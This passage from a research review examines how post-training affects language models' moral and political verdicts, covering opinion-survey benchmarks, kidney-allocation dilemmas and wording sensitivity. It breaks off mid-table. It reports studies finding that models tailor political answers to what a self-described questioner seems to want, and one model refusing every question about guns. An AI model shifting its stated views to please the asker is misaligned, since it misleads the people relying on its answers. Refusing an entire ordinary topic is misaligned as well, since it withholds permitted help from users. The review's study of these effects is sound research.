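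Profiles based on the six moral foundations did not improve on the existing baselines. Russo and colleagues suggest that six broad categories give a model too little guidance. This is plausible, because "care" could support either paying for the brother's degree or saving the money for the children. A test with randomly chosen values would help show how much the human frequencies contribute, but the paper doesn't report one.

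Because most users see only one reply, Russo and colleagues also tried combining several profiles into a single rationale that covers a range of views, an approach known as Overton pluralism. A hundred participants each compared five of these rationales with ordinary ones. They rated the combined versions as more pluralistic, at 4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The team reports that preference as statistically significant, but a split of 258 to 242 in 500 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

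### Who should get the kidney

Forum posts are long and messy, which makes it hard to tell why a model and a crowd disagree. Dickerson and colleagues used much simpler cases, in which the model chooses which of two patients, each described by a few attributes, gets the only available kidney. The study, led from Penn State, appeared in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. According to Fetzer (2026), in the Penn State news article *Who gets the kidney?*, the human choices came from earlier experiments whose participants had no specified medical training.

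When two patients differed only in age or in how much they drank, models nearly always favored the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Models agreed with people less reliably when the patients differed in number of dependents. People favored the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer.

Models differed more from people when attributes conflicted. Dickerson and colleagues built eight patient profiles from three attributes: age 30 or 70, one drink a month or five a day, and either good general health or skin cancer in remission. They compared every pair. People generally put age ahead of drinking, whereas many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who rarely drank. People made exceptions, such as choosing an older patient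 over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

These priorities partly depended on the setup. The models' earlier answers stayed in the conversation, much as a person would remember theirs. When the team asked about each pair in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked age first instead, so GPT-4o did not consistently rank sobriety above youth.

A further set of cases, which describes patients by attributes such as criminal record, waiting time and expected years of life gained, shows the same pattern as the forum data. When one patient was better on every attribute, human agreement typically exceeded 90% and models matched the human choice. On pairs designed to divide people, most models often chose against the human majority. This failure differs from overconfidence, in which a model exaggerates the majority view but still chooses the majority's patient.

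The models were also overconfident. Across the 14 pairs in the first experiment, 17.3% of human choices differed from the most common human choice. Depending on the model, 0.2% to 6.2% of answers differed from that model's own most common choice.

### Indecision and what reduced the difference

Dickerson and colleagues added an option to flip a coin, to distinguish firm disagreement from shared doubt. People used it across most of the pairs of patients, but models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but much less often than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. In Fetzer's article, Hosseini suggests that people may flip the coin because they don't want to be responsible for the choice. If so, the human rate overstates moral uncertainty, and there is less reason to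 expect a model that feels no responsibility to match it.

Fine-tuning on human decisions reduced the difference between the models and people. The team trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on 1,320 other choices by the same people. Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, or from 45.2% to 65.8% when the coin was an option. The models' preferences about drinking and dependents moved closer to people's, and models that had never flipped the coin began to do so. This fits the earlier argument that instruction tuning removes disagreement because of its data, since the same kind of training taught the models to express some disagreement when the examples contained it. Showing a model 20 of one person's past choices in the prompt barely helped it predict that person's other choices.

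Dickerson and colleagues consider the fine-tuned models still badly calibrated. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were on choices where the person hadn't flipped, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had. But this test is harsh, because a model could match the human distribution perfectly and still do badly on it. If a random quarter of people flipped the coin on every pair and a model did so a quarter of the time, 75% of the model's flips would count as wrong and it would miss 75% of the human ones. Accuracy is limited in a similar way. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices reached 77.6%, so Qwen may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict from these attributes.

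### Verdicts that change with the wording

All of these results use one main wording per question, and wording matters a lot. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (the March 2026 study that also tested reasoning modes) changed how 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole were told while keeping the underlying conflict the same. Four models judged every version, choosing among verdicts that correspond to the forum's five codes.

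| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same prompt repeated) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edits, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Cues such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

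Trivial edits changed verdicts no more than asking the same question again did. Just retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, which is a concern for the Moral Dilemma Dataset because its published examples are in the third person. Russo and colleagues checked that people who read the retellings could answer questions about the facts as well as people who read the originals, but not whether they would reach the same moral verdicts. Their prompt also asks for the verdict before the reason, and the opposite order might have produced different shares.

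This is less damaging than it looks because only 58% of the changes caused by rewriting the story moved the narrator between blamed and not blamed. The rest would not affect a measure with only those two verdicts. The study also has no human answers to the rewritten posts, and people's verdicts might shift with the narrator too, in which case some of the models' changes would be human-like.

Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases. When a model had originally said that nobody was at fault, rewriting the story changed the verdict 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other party. One narrator asked whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

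A model can give the same verdict almost every time a dilemma is worded one way and a different verdict when it is worded another way. GPT-4.1 gave identical verdicts in three runs for 96.1% of posts, but 17.2% of its verdicts changed when the point of view changed. Asking 32 times with one prompt, as Russo and colleagues did, would miss that variation. Spreading the 32 requests over several wordings would probably bring the model's verdicts closer to an even split on contested dilemmas, but a model whose verdicts vary with wording does not necessarily understand why people disagree.

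Changing the answer format can shift the result by as much as the gap being measured. In a sample balanced across verdicts, models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when the prompt asked for a verdict first. When they received only the dilemma, they mostly offered support and practical advice, and they blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases. In this format, 21.0% of the replies to unedited posts gave no verdict. Another model classified these free-form replies, and two human annotators agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time, so some of the 55.0% in the table is classification error. Still, much of the models' confidence in the forced-choice studies may come from the demand for a verdict.

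None of the three studies included a base model. Even the "base models" in the kidney paper's fine-tuning experiment had already gone through post-training. The studies therefore can't show which training stage narrowed the models' verdicts, because that requires comparing matched pairs of models from before and after each stage.

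## Opinion surveys and the groups whose views models reflect

Opinion polls can show whose views a model shares because they record respondents' age, income and politics, which forum comments rarely reveal. Using polls, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's post-trained models answered more like liberal, educated and well-off Americans than like other groups. Later papers often cite this result as evidence that training on human feedback favors the views of particular people.

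Few of the poll questions ask for a moral verdict. Some ask for a prediction, such as whether abortion will be legal in 2050. Others ask about the respondent's own life, such as how many of the guns at home are kept loaded, which makes little sense to ask a language model. A few are moral, such as whether it is acceptable for a white person to darken their skin for a Halloween costume. A shift in a model's answers to these polls is therefore mainly a shift in political and social opinion, and separate evidence is needed to show whether its moral verdicts shift too.

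### The OpinionQA score

Santurkar and colleagues' OpinionQA dataset covers the 1,498 Pew questions and 60 demographic groups described earlier. The questions come from 15 polls taken between 2017 and 2021. The team put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Four were base models, and the developers had tuned the other five on human demonstrations or feedback.

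A model's representativeness score for a group is

1 − average of *W*(model, group) / (*N* − 1),

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers to a question and *N* is the number of options. A perfect match scores 1. On a yes-or-no question, 0.95 means that the model's share of "yes" is 5 percentage points from the group's.

Each of the 60 groups was closer in its views to the US population as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the population's views about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other's on climate change.

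### Which groups the models resembled

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (instruction tuning) | text-davinci-003 (plus RLHF) | AI21 j1-grande (base) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
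| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.789 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people with low incomes and people with little schooling.Text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of liberals, people with high incomes and people with the most schooling.

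text-davinci-003 scores lower than davinci for every group in the table, including liberals. It "moved toward" liberals only relative to conservatives, since its score is 0.053 lower than davinci's for liberals and 0.090 lower for conservatives. This comparison is loose because text-davinci-002 and 003 (MoCa's davinci-v2 and v3) started from a code model instead of davinci. The liberals' lead over conservatives doubled from 0.019 in 002 to 0.038 in 003, which added preference training, so about half of the lead was already there after instruction tuning.

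AI21's tuned model did not change in this way and was still closest to moderates, people on low incomes and people with little schooling. Its score for conservatives fell by 0.020 while its score for liberals barely moved, but that small change disappears in a check described below. Santurkar and colleagues warn that AI21 may have already given j1-grande some instruction tuning, which would hide part of the effect.

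The lean also varies by topic. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion. Across combinations of topic and demographic trait, the group that text-davinci-003 matched best overall was also its best match on that topic only 57.5% of the time. An overall political score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer a question about the morality of divorce, for example.

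### The commonest view in place of a range of views

Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%. For example, its answers approved of Joe Biden's job performance more than 99% of the time, a higher approval rate than among Democrats.

Santurkar and colleagues then checked which political group's answers the model was giving. They sharpened each group's answers by raising every answer's share to the power of 1,000 and rescaling (a temperature of 0.001), which put nearly all the weight on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, only text-davinci-003 was close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates.

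Text-davinci-003's most common answers match those of Democrats very well, but its full answer distributions leave out the Democrats who disagree with their party's usual view. The same gap between majority agreement and distributional agreement appeared on moral stories, and it fits the prediction that preference training concentrates a model's answers on the view it already favors. Text-davinci-002, which had no RLHF, did not concentrate its answers on the most common one in this way.

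Telling a model which group to imitate helped only a little. Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt for each of 22 groups and counted only the best result for each question, which is a generous way to score. Most models improved, but they still matched some groups' views better than others'.

### Would an even split score as well?

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* raises the main objection to these findings. After the paper's correction for option order, base models spread their answers nearly evenly across the options, whatever the question. A model that does this will seem to represent any group whose answers are also close to evenly split. In the Pew polls, those groups are moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues found base models represent best. The groups furthest from an even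 split include widowed people and those aged 65 or over, whom all nine models represented badly.

Suppose a question has four ordered options. Group A's answers split 40/30/20/10 across them, and group B's split 70/20/5/5. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.83 for group A and 0.65 for group B, although its answers contain no information about either group.

OpinionQA's figures support this part of the objection. When Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in random order, the four base models' scores for the general population ranged only from 0.804 to 0.814. The highest score of all nine models went to ada, which has 350 million parameters. So small a model seems unlikely to have learned the most accurate picture of American opinion. The base models also put 13% to 21% of their probability on declining to answer, compared with 1.5% of people and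 the 20% that an even split over five options would give.

So the base models' apparent closeness to poorer and less educated Americans is probably an artifact. *Questioning the Survey Responses* also suggests that the shift after RLHF could come from the same biases. Its researchers couldn't check this for OpenAI's models because running them on the opinion polls would have exceeded the budget. The shuffled results from Santurkar and colleagues offer a partial check. The table gives the score for liberals minus that for conservatives, and the score for people with incomes of $100,000 or more minus that for people with incomes under $30,000.

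| Model | Liberal lead, survey order | Liberal lead, shuffled | High-income lead, survey order | High-income lead, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.031 | −0.024 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | +0.008 | −0.017 | −0.023 | −0.023 |
| davinci | +0.001 | −0.009 | −0.024 | −0.021 |
| text-davinci-001 | +0.008 | +0.030 | −0.006 | +0.002 |
| text-davinci-002 | +0.019 | +0.041 | +0.006 | +0.008 |
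| text-davinci-003 | +0.038 | +0.047 | +0.016 | +0.018 |

Shuffling the answer options widened the liberal lead in OpenAI's tuned models, which suggests that option order did not create it. The small liberal lead in AI21's tuned model vanished, so it was probably an artifact of option order. Each question had only one random order, which is less thorough than averaging over all possible orders, but shuffling still keeps a preference for the letter A from pushing answers toward the same end of every scale.

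Shuffling the answer options also changes which training stage appears to produce the liberal lead. With shuffled options, text-davinci-001 and 002, both instruction-tuned on human-written demonstrations, already had liberal leads of 0.030 and 0.041. Preference training added 0.006, but the published tables have no error margins, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

Confidence alone may explain some of the reordering too. In the four-option example, a model that always chose the first option would score 0.67 for group A and 0.85 for group B. A's lead of 0.18 becomes an equal lead for B, although the model has only become more certain. With shuffled options, davinci favored people on low incomes by 0.021 and text-davinci-003 favored those on high incomes by 0.018, which is about the reversal that certainty alone would produce. On politics, davinci favored conservatives by 0.009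 and text-davinci-003 favored liberals by 0.047, roughly five times as much. This rough calculation assumes that the groups being compared share the same most common answer. It suggests that the income shift may have little to do with the views of the rich, and that the political shift is mostly real.

Free-text answers avoid the problem of option letters. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 of Pew's economic questions in an interview format, and a language model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. The base models' average Wasserstein distance from people, not divided by its maximum, was between 0.42 and 0.46, compared with 0.58 for an even split and 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained models. On a measure that ignores the order of the options, the base models did only slightly better than the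 even split. The base models therefore seem to contain some real information about public opinion that multiple-choice questions mostly fail to bring out. Option letters can't explain the post-trained models' poor match.

### Annotators, guidelines and data

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the people who had annotated data for InstructGPT. Those annotators were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. This resemblance is the usual explanation for the shift, but Santurkar and colleagues point out in a footnote that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the annotators or data behind its production models, so the match doesn't show that the scores reflect the annotators' opinions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the demographic figures come from a voluntary survey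 of annotators.

Reward models should offer a more direct test, since they are fitted to the annotators' choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, scored seven open reward models on OpinionQA questions and found that they best matched people from the American South with little formal education. This seems to count against the annotator explanation, but it is hard to tell because of the method used and because none of the seven models was OpenAI's. Elle turned rewards into shares by dividing the exponential of each option's reward by the sum for all options. In the earlier example of a 60/40 vote, that would give shares of 60/40, whereas a language model that started evenly split and was trained on the same rewards with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 would end up at 98/2. A reward model's shares can therefore be nearly even, and match groups whose opinions are nearly evenly split,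 even when training on its rewards would push a language model strongly to one side.

Annotators' politics may matter less than their instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. These annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and members of a separate group who had produced no training data agreed with each other about 77% of the time. People who have passed the same test and follow the same guidelines presumably make more similar choices than their backgrounds would suggest. If so, recruiting more conservatives without changing the guidelines might not change the model much.

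*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats selecting annotators, instructing them, checking their work and handling disagreement as separate decisions, and finds that developers make them in very different ways. These differences could be why AI21's model didn't shift as OpenAI's did, although AI21's data may also have contained little political content.

Instruction data are another candidate, and a good one, because the shuffled scores show a liberal lead before any RLHF. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used two language models to classify samples of the text behind several open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of it:

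| Training data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| Four pretraining datasets | 1.66 to 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 instruction tuning | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 DPO | 4.46 |

Only 2% to 3% of the post-training documents were political, so these ratios describe a small part of the data. The direction in which DPO moves a model depends on how the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones, which a count of documents doesn't measure. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text correlated with the models' own at 0.88, and the relationship was already present in most base models. Much of the lean may therefore come from pretraining, and post-training may strengthen it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give this idea some support in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, where they found in controlled experiments that post-training exaggerates imbalances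 in its data.

Training models to decline contentious questions could also distort the results if the models declined selectively. This effect must be small on OpinionQA, because OpenAI's three large tuned models assigned only 2% to 4% of their probability to the refusal option, much less than the base models did. The effect could be much larger in ordinary conversation, where a chatbot can decline in its own words.

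### Comparisons between countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The team, from Anthropic, compared the answers of one of the company's models with those of people in each country, measuring similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers most similar to those of Russians.

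The model's answers were also far less divided than people's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it.

One example is a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Americans and Russians called it morally unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%. It gave 67% to the answer that it depends on the situation. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, "morally unacceptable" rose to 74% and "morally acceptable" fell to 0.5%, although 42% of Russians had chosen the latter. A single question can't establish a pattern, but in both cases the model understated disagreement on this moral question, as it did on the political ones.

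Durmus and colleagues expected the amount of RLHF to change whose opinions the model resembled, and were surprised to find no strong effect. Most of their annotators were North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, unlike InstructGPT's. This would fit the annotator explanation, but the study compared countries, so it would have missed a shift from one group of Americans to another. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), however, found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that common preference-training procedures create disparities in how well models reflect opinions from different countries. The effect probably depends on the procedure and the data.

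The near-uniform objection applies to these surveys too. *Questioning the Survey Responses* found that the models it tested best matched the countries whose answers were closest to an even split. But the objection can't easily explain the results for Anthropic's model on questions like the one about democracy, where its answers were far from even.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The political lean has lasted. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans on OpinionQA, a gap of 0.047. Text-davinci-003, released more than two years earlier, scored slightly higher for both groups, at 0.718 and 0.679, a gap of 0.039. Dierking and colleagues found that, before any one-sided training, their model chose the liberal group's position on 82% of political questions where the majorities of two opposed groups differed.

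Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,540 Pew questions. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions, which is a modest lean, since a model with no lean would be at about 50%. On the 293 questions that most divide the parties, the range was 75% to 82%.

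*PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-played scenarios to score eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while xAI's Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. This suggests that post-training doesn't have to produce a liberal model, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of Grok's score comes from xAI's post-training and how much from its choice of pretraining text.

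Some models avoid taking a position, which a forced-choice survey would hide. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Gemma, one of Google's open models, refused every question about access to guns. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its replies to the first test question. Few users of such a model will see it state outright any lean that a multiple-choice survey finds.

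These tests often combine moral and political questions in one score. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz that Törnberg and Schimmel also used, includes statements about both economics and personal morality. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) gives the example "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". A model could therefore reach the same total through its views on tax or its views on sex. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites research that found that most models favor particular policies, but found too little evidence of a consistent ideology across areas. Kirgis's ratings of moral-foundations vignettes measure moral judgments more directly. They also leaned liberal, but the study included no base models.

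The models' lean also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated 500 of the most partisan questions, adding a sentence beforehand in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. The rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one, measured by the change in Wasserstein distance.

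Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models already treat the default questioner as a liberal academic. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, even with no information about the questioner. Introducing the questioner as a university researcher barely changed the models' answers. This fits the suspicion, but it would also happen if the introduction contained no political information and the models ignored it.

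Törnberg and Schimmel's other main argument is weaker. The models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right for the self-described Republican (correlation 0.80), which they take as a sign of accommodation instead of a fixed ideology. But the size of a shift is the starting point minus the end point, so a model that starts further left will tend to shift more even if the end points are unrelated to the starting points. The sample also has only six models. The reversal itself is much better evidence, because a model that gives Republican answers to a self-described Republican can still express those views, whatever its default answer is.

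## The same model before and after post-training

A base model and the post-trained model made from it share the same pretraining text, size and architecture. If researchers question both in the same way and the verdicts differ, post-training must have caused the difference. Most of the studies so far couldn't make this comparison because they had no base models.

Most post-trained models have gone through both instruction tuning and preference training, so comparing a model before and after post-training can't separate their effects. Differences can also come from the chat format that post-training introduces, in which special markers divide a prompt into turns. Researchers also often ask the two models for their answers in different ways, which can affect the results. With closed models, it can be unclear whether one model was built from the other. In two of the studies below, researchers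 paired OpenAI's davinci-002 with GPT-3.5-turbo without knowing whether they were related in this way.

The near-even answers that complicated the opinion surveys are a problem here too. A base model's closeness to people's answers is weak evidence of agreement unless the model is closer than an even split would be, or its probabilities rise and fall with people's.

### SimBench's datasets and score

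SimBench, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues released in October 2025, combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include European and African opinion surveys, personality tests, choices between lotteries, ratings of jokes and general-knowledge quizzes. The main set has 7,167 questions, at most 500 from each dataset, along with the share of people who chose each option. A second set has 6,343 cases from five large surveys and covers particular groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

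Only two of SimBench's 20 datasets are directly about moral judgment. One has 500 self-driving-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, and the other has 15 cases based on three classic scenarios, including the switch version of the trolley problem. Together they make up about 7% of the main set. A few of the survey questions also touch on morality, but SimBench is mostly evidence about human answers in general.

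The score compares a model's error with the error of an even split:

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split)).

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. With two options, it equals the absolute difference in proportions used earlier. Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average error over the whole dataset, because its error on a single question is zero when people split evenly. If that average is 0.20 and 70% of people accept an act, the base model that gave "acceptable" 45% would score −25, the post-trained model that gave it 100% would score −50, and a model that gave it 65% would score 75.

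The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 averaged over both sets. Even the top models did worse on the Moral Machine and lotteries than on ordinary survey questions. They also did worse when asked about a particular group than about the whole population, by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose these questions because groups differ a lot on them, so those losses are probably near the upper end of the range.

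### The gain from post-training and human disagreement

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They attribute the difference to "instruction tuning", but they also use that term for models that went through DPO, so the term covers post-training as a whole.

The effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed, measured by the normalized entropy of their answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly over all the options. Where people agreed most, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8 and became a loss above that. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.94 for averages over groups of questions, but individual questions varied far more. A regression that included human entropy, the dataset and the model explained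 only 17% of the variation in error.

At an entropy of 0.8, a majority of people still choose the same answer. The split is about 76/24 on a question with two options and something like 55/25/15/5 on one with four. If the same crossing point held for moral verdicts, post-training would make a model's estimates worse wherever fewer than about three quarters of people agreed. That would cover roughly half of the Moral Dilemma Dataset, although Russo and colleagues chose its dilemmas to include plenty of disagreement.

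The falling line doesn't show that base models understand disagreement. For example, a base model might answer 50/50 to every question, while its post-trained version always gives the majority's answer 90%. On a 95/5 question their errors are 0.45 and 0.05, so post-training looks like a large improvement. On a 55/45 question their errors are 0.05 and 0.35. The two models tie at 70/30, an entropy of 0.88, which is fairly close to the real crossing point. Any pair in which the base model is less certain would produce a similar line.

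The scores are better evidence that the base models' predictions contain some information about human moral judgments. Excluding two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, 13 of the 16 base models beat the even split, though none by much. The best, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, meaning its error was about a sixth lower than the even split's.

These scores are also rare evidence of how size affects models without post-training. The Qwen2.5 base models score −3.0 at half a billion parameters, 8.8 at 7 billion and 13.3 at 72 billion. OLMo-2's scores also rise with size, while Llama 3.1's fall from 4.1 at 8 billion to 1.2 at 70 billion. So larger base models usually match people's answers better, at least when the test covers much more than morality. Scores rise more with size among the post-trained models. Post-training raised the score in seven of the 13 pairs, all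 with at least 12 billion parameters, and lowered it in the other six, all with 13 billion or fewer.

### Verdicts compared with forecasts

The largest weakness of SimBench's comparison is that it uses letter probabilities for base models but stated percentages for post-trained ones. Some of the 40-point gain could therefore come from asking for an estimate, which produces a spread of answers more easily than asking the model to choose one.

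Post-training would have looked much worse if base and post-trained models had both been scored using letter probabilities, since many post-trained models scored far below zero that way. That result is about as close as SimBench comes to testing the prediction, from the theory of preference training, that a model's own answers will bunch together. Hu and colleagues present the falling line as strong support for the theory, but the line uses post-trained models' forecasts of what other people would say, not the models' own verdicts.

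Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the good and bad effects of post-training with a mediation analysis using two regressions. The first estimated that post-training lowers the normalized entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. The second estimated that the score rises by 15.6 points for each unit of entropy. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 1.74 points from reduced spread. The remaining effect was a gain of 6.46 points, for a total gain of 4.72. They attribute the 6.46-point gain mainly to better instruction-following, but it would also include any effect of switching from letter probabilities to stated percentages, so I would put little weight on the exact split.

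OLMo-2 is the only family for which SimBench includes the intermediate stages:

| OLMo-2 size | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Instruction tuning lowered the score at all three sizes, and DPO then raised it at the two larger ones. One would expect the opposite if preference training caused most of the decline. But the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model was probably just bad at writing percentages, since it is unlikely to have lost its knowledge of human opinion in one stage and regained it in the next.

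Hu and colleagues used letter probabilities to read the two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, just as they did for base models, so these comparisons involve no change of method. Centaur, which was built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 8.5 against its base model's 1.2. Minitaur, the 8-billion-parameter version, scored 14.5 against 4.1. Like their base models, both did better where people disagreed. This suggests that further training doesn't have to remove the spread if the training data contain it.

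### Distances on opinion and personality questions

Sorensen and colleagues measured both models in each pair by the probabilities of the answer letters. To get the base models to answer with a letter, they put three example questions with randomly chosen answers before each real one, and they averaged over five such prompts. They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and 120 from a personality inventory. The opinion questions include a few moral ones, such as whether divorce is morally acceptable. The personality items, such as "Make friends easily", are unrelated to moral judgment.

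The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance between model and human answer distributions before and after post-training. The last column repeats the US comparison with each model's probabilities randomly shuffled among the options.

| Pair | US | Japan | Germany | Personality | US, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.22 → 0.32 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
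| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B → chat | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B → chat | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B → tuned | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

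Post-training increased the distance in every comparison except GPT-3.5-turbo's on personality, and that is the pair whose relationship nobody outside OpenAI can confirm.

Alpaca and Tulu had only instruction tuning. Tulu's answers still moved about as far from people's as those of the Llama 2 chat models, which had RLHF, while Alpaca's moved much less on the opinion questions. Instruction tuning alone can therefore cause a large loss of distributional agreement, and the size of the loss probably depends on the instruction data. This fits the earlier argument that training on one target answer per prompt is enough to remove the spread in a model's answers.

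The shuffled column helps answer the noise objection. Shuffling preserves the spread of a model's answers but removes any information about which options people prefer. It increased the base models' distance from Americans by 0.07 to 0.14, so their answers contain some information about opinion. But it increased the post-trained models' distance by 0.09 to 0.17, so their answers contain at least as much. In all six pairs, the gap between the base and post-trained models was at least as large after shuffling as before, so the base models' advantage seems to come almost entirely from being less certain.

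The base models were too uncertain. Their entropies ranged from 1.19 to 1.40, while the average entropy of Americans' answers was 0.99. All but one of the post-trained models were too certain, with entropies of 0.51 to 0.81. The exception, Alpaca, had the entropy closest to people's, at 1.15, but the answers of its base model, LLaMA, were still a smaller distance from people's answers.

Letter probabilities may also exaggerate how much post-training harmed the smaller Llama 2 chat model. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the model's written answers often differed from the letter it gave the highest probability.

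### Clear and ambiguous cases in MoralChoice

MoralChoice comes closest to testing moral verdicts alone before and after post-training. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced it with 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones, each offering two actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the street can either slow down or accelerate. In a high-ambiguity one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help end her life. The scenarios draw on ten rules of common morality, grouped under "Do not harm" and "Do not violate trust".

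*Modular Pluralism* (2024) compares base and post-trained models on these scenarios, again using token probabilities. The target is 100% on the better action in clear cases and 50/50 in ambiguous ones. The first two rows of the table are calculations for imaginary models, and the rest are average Jensen-Shannon distances from the targets. The last column is for the panel method described below.

| Model | Clear | Ambiguous | All | All, with panel |
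|---|---|---|---|---|
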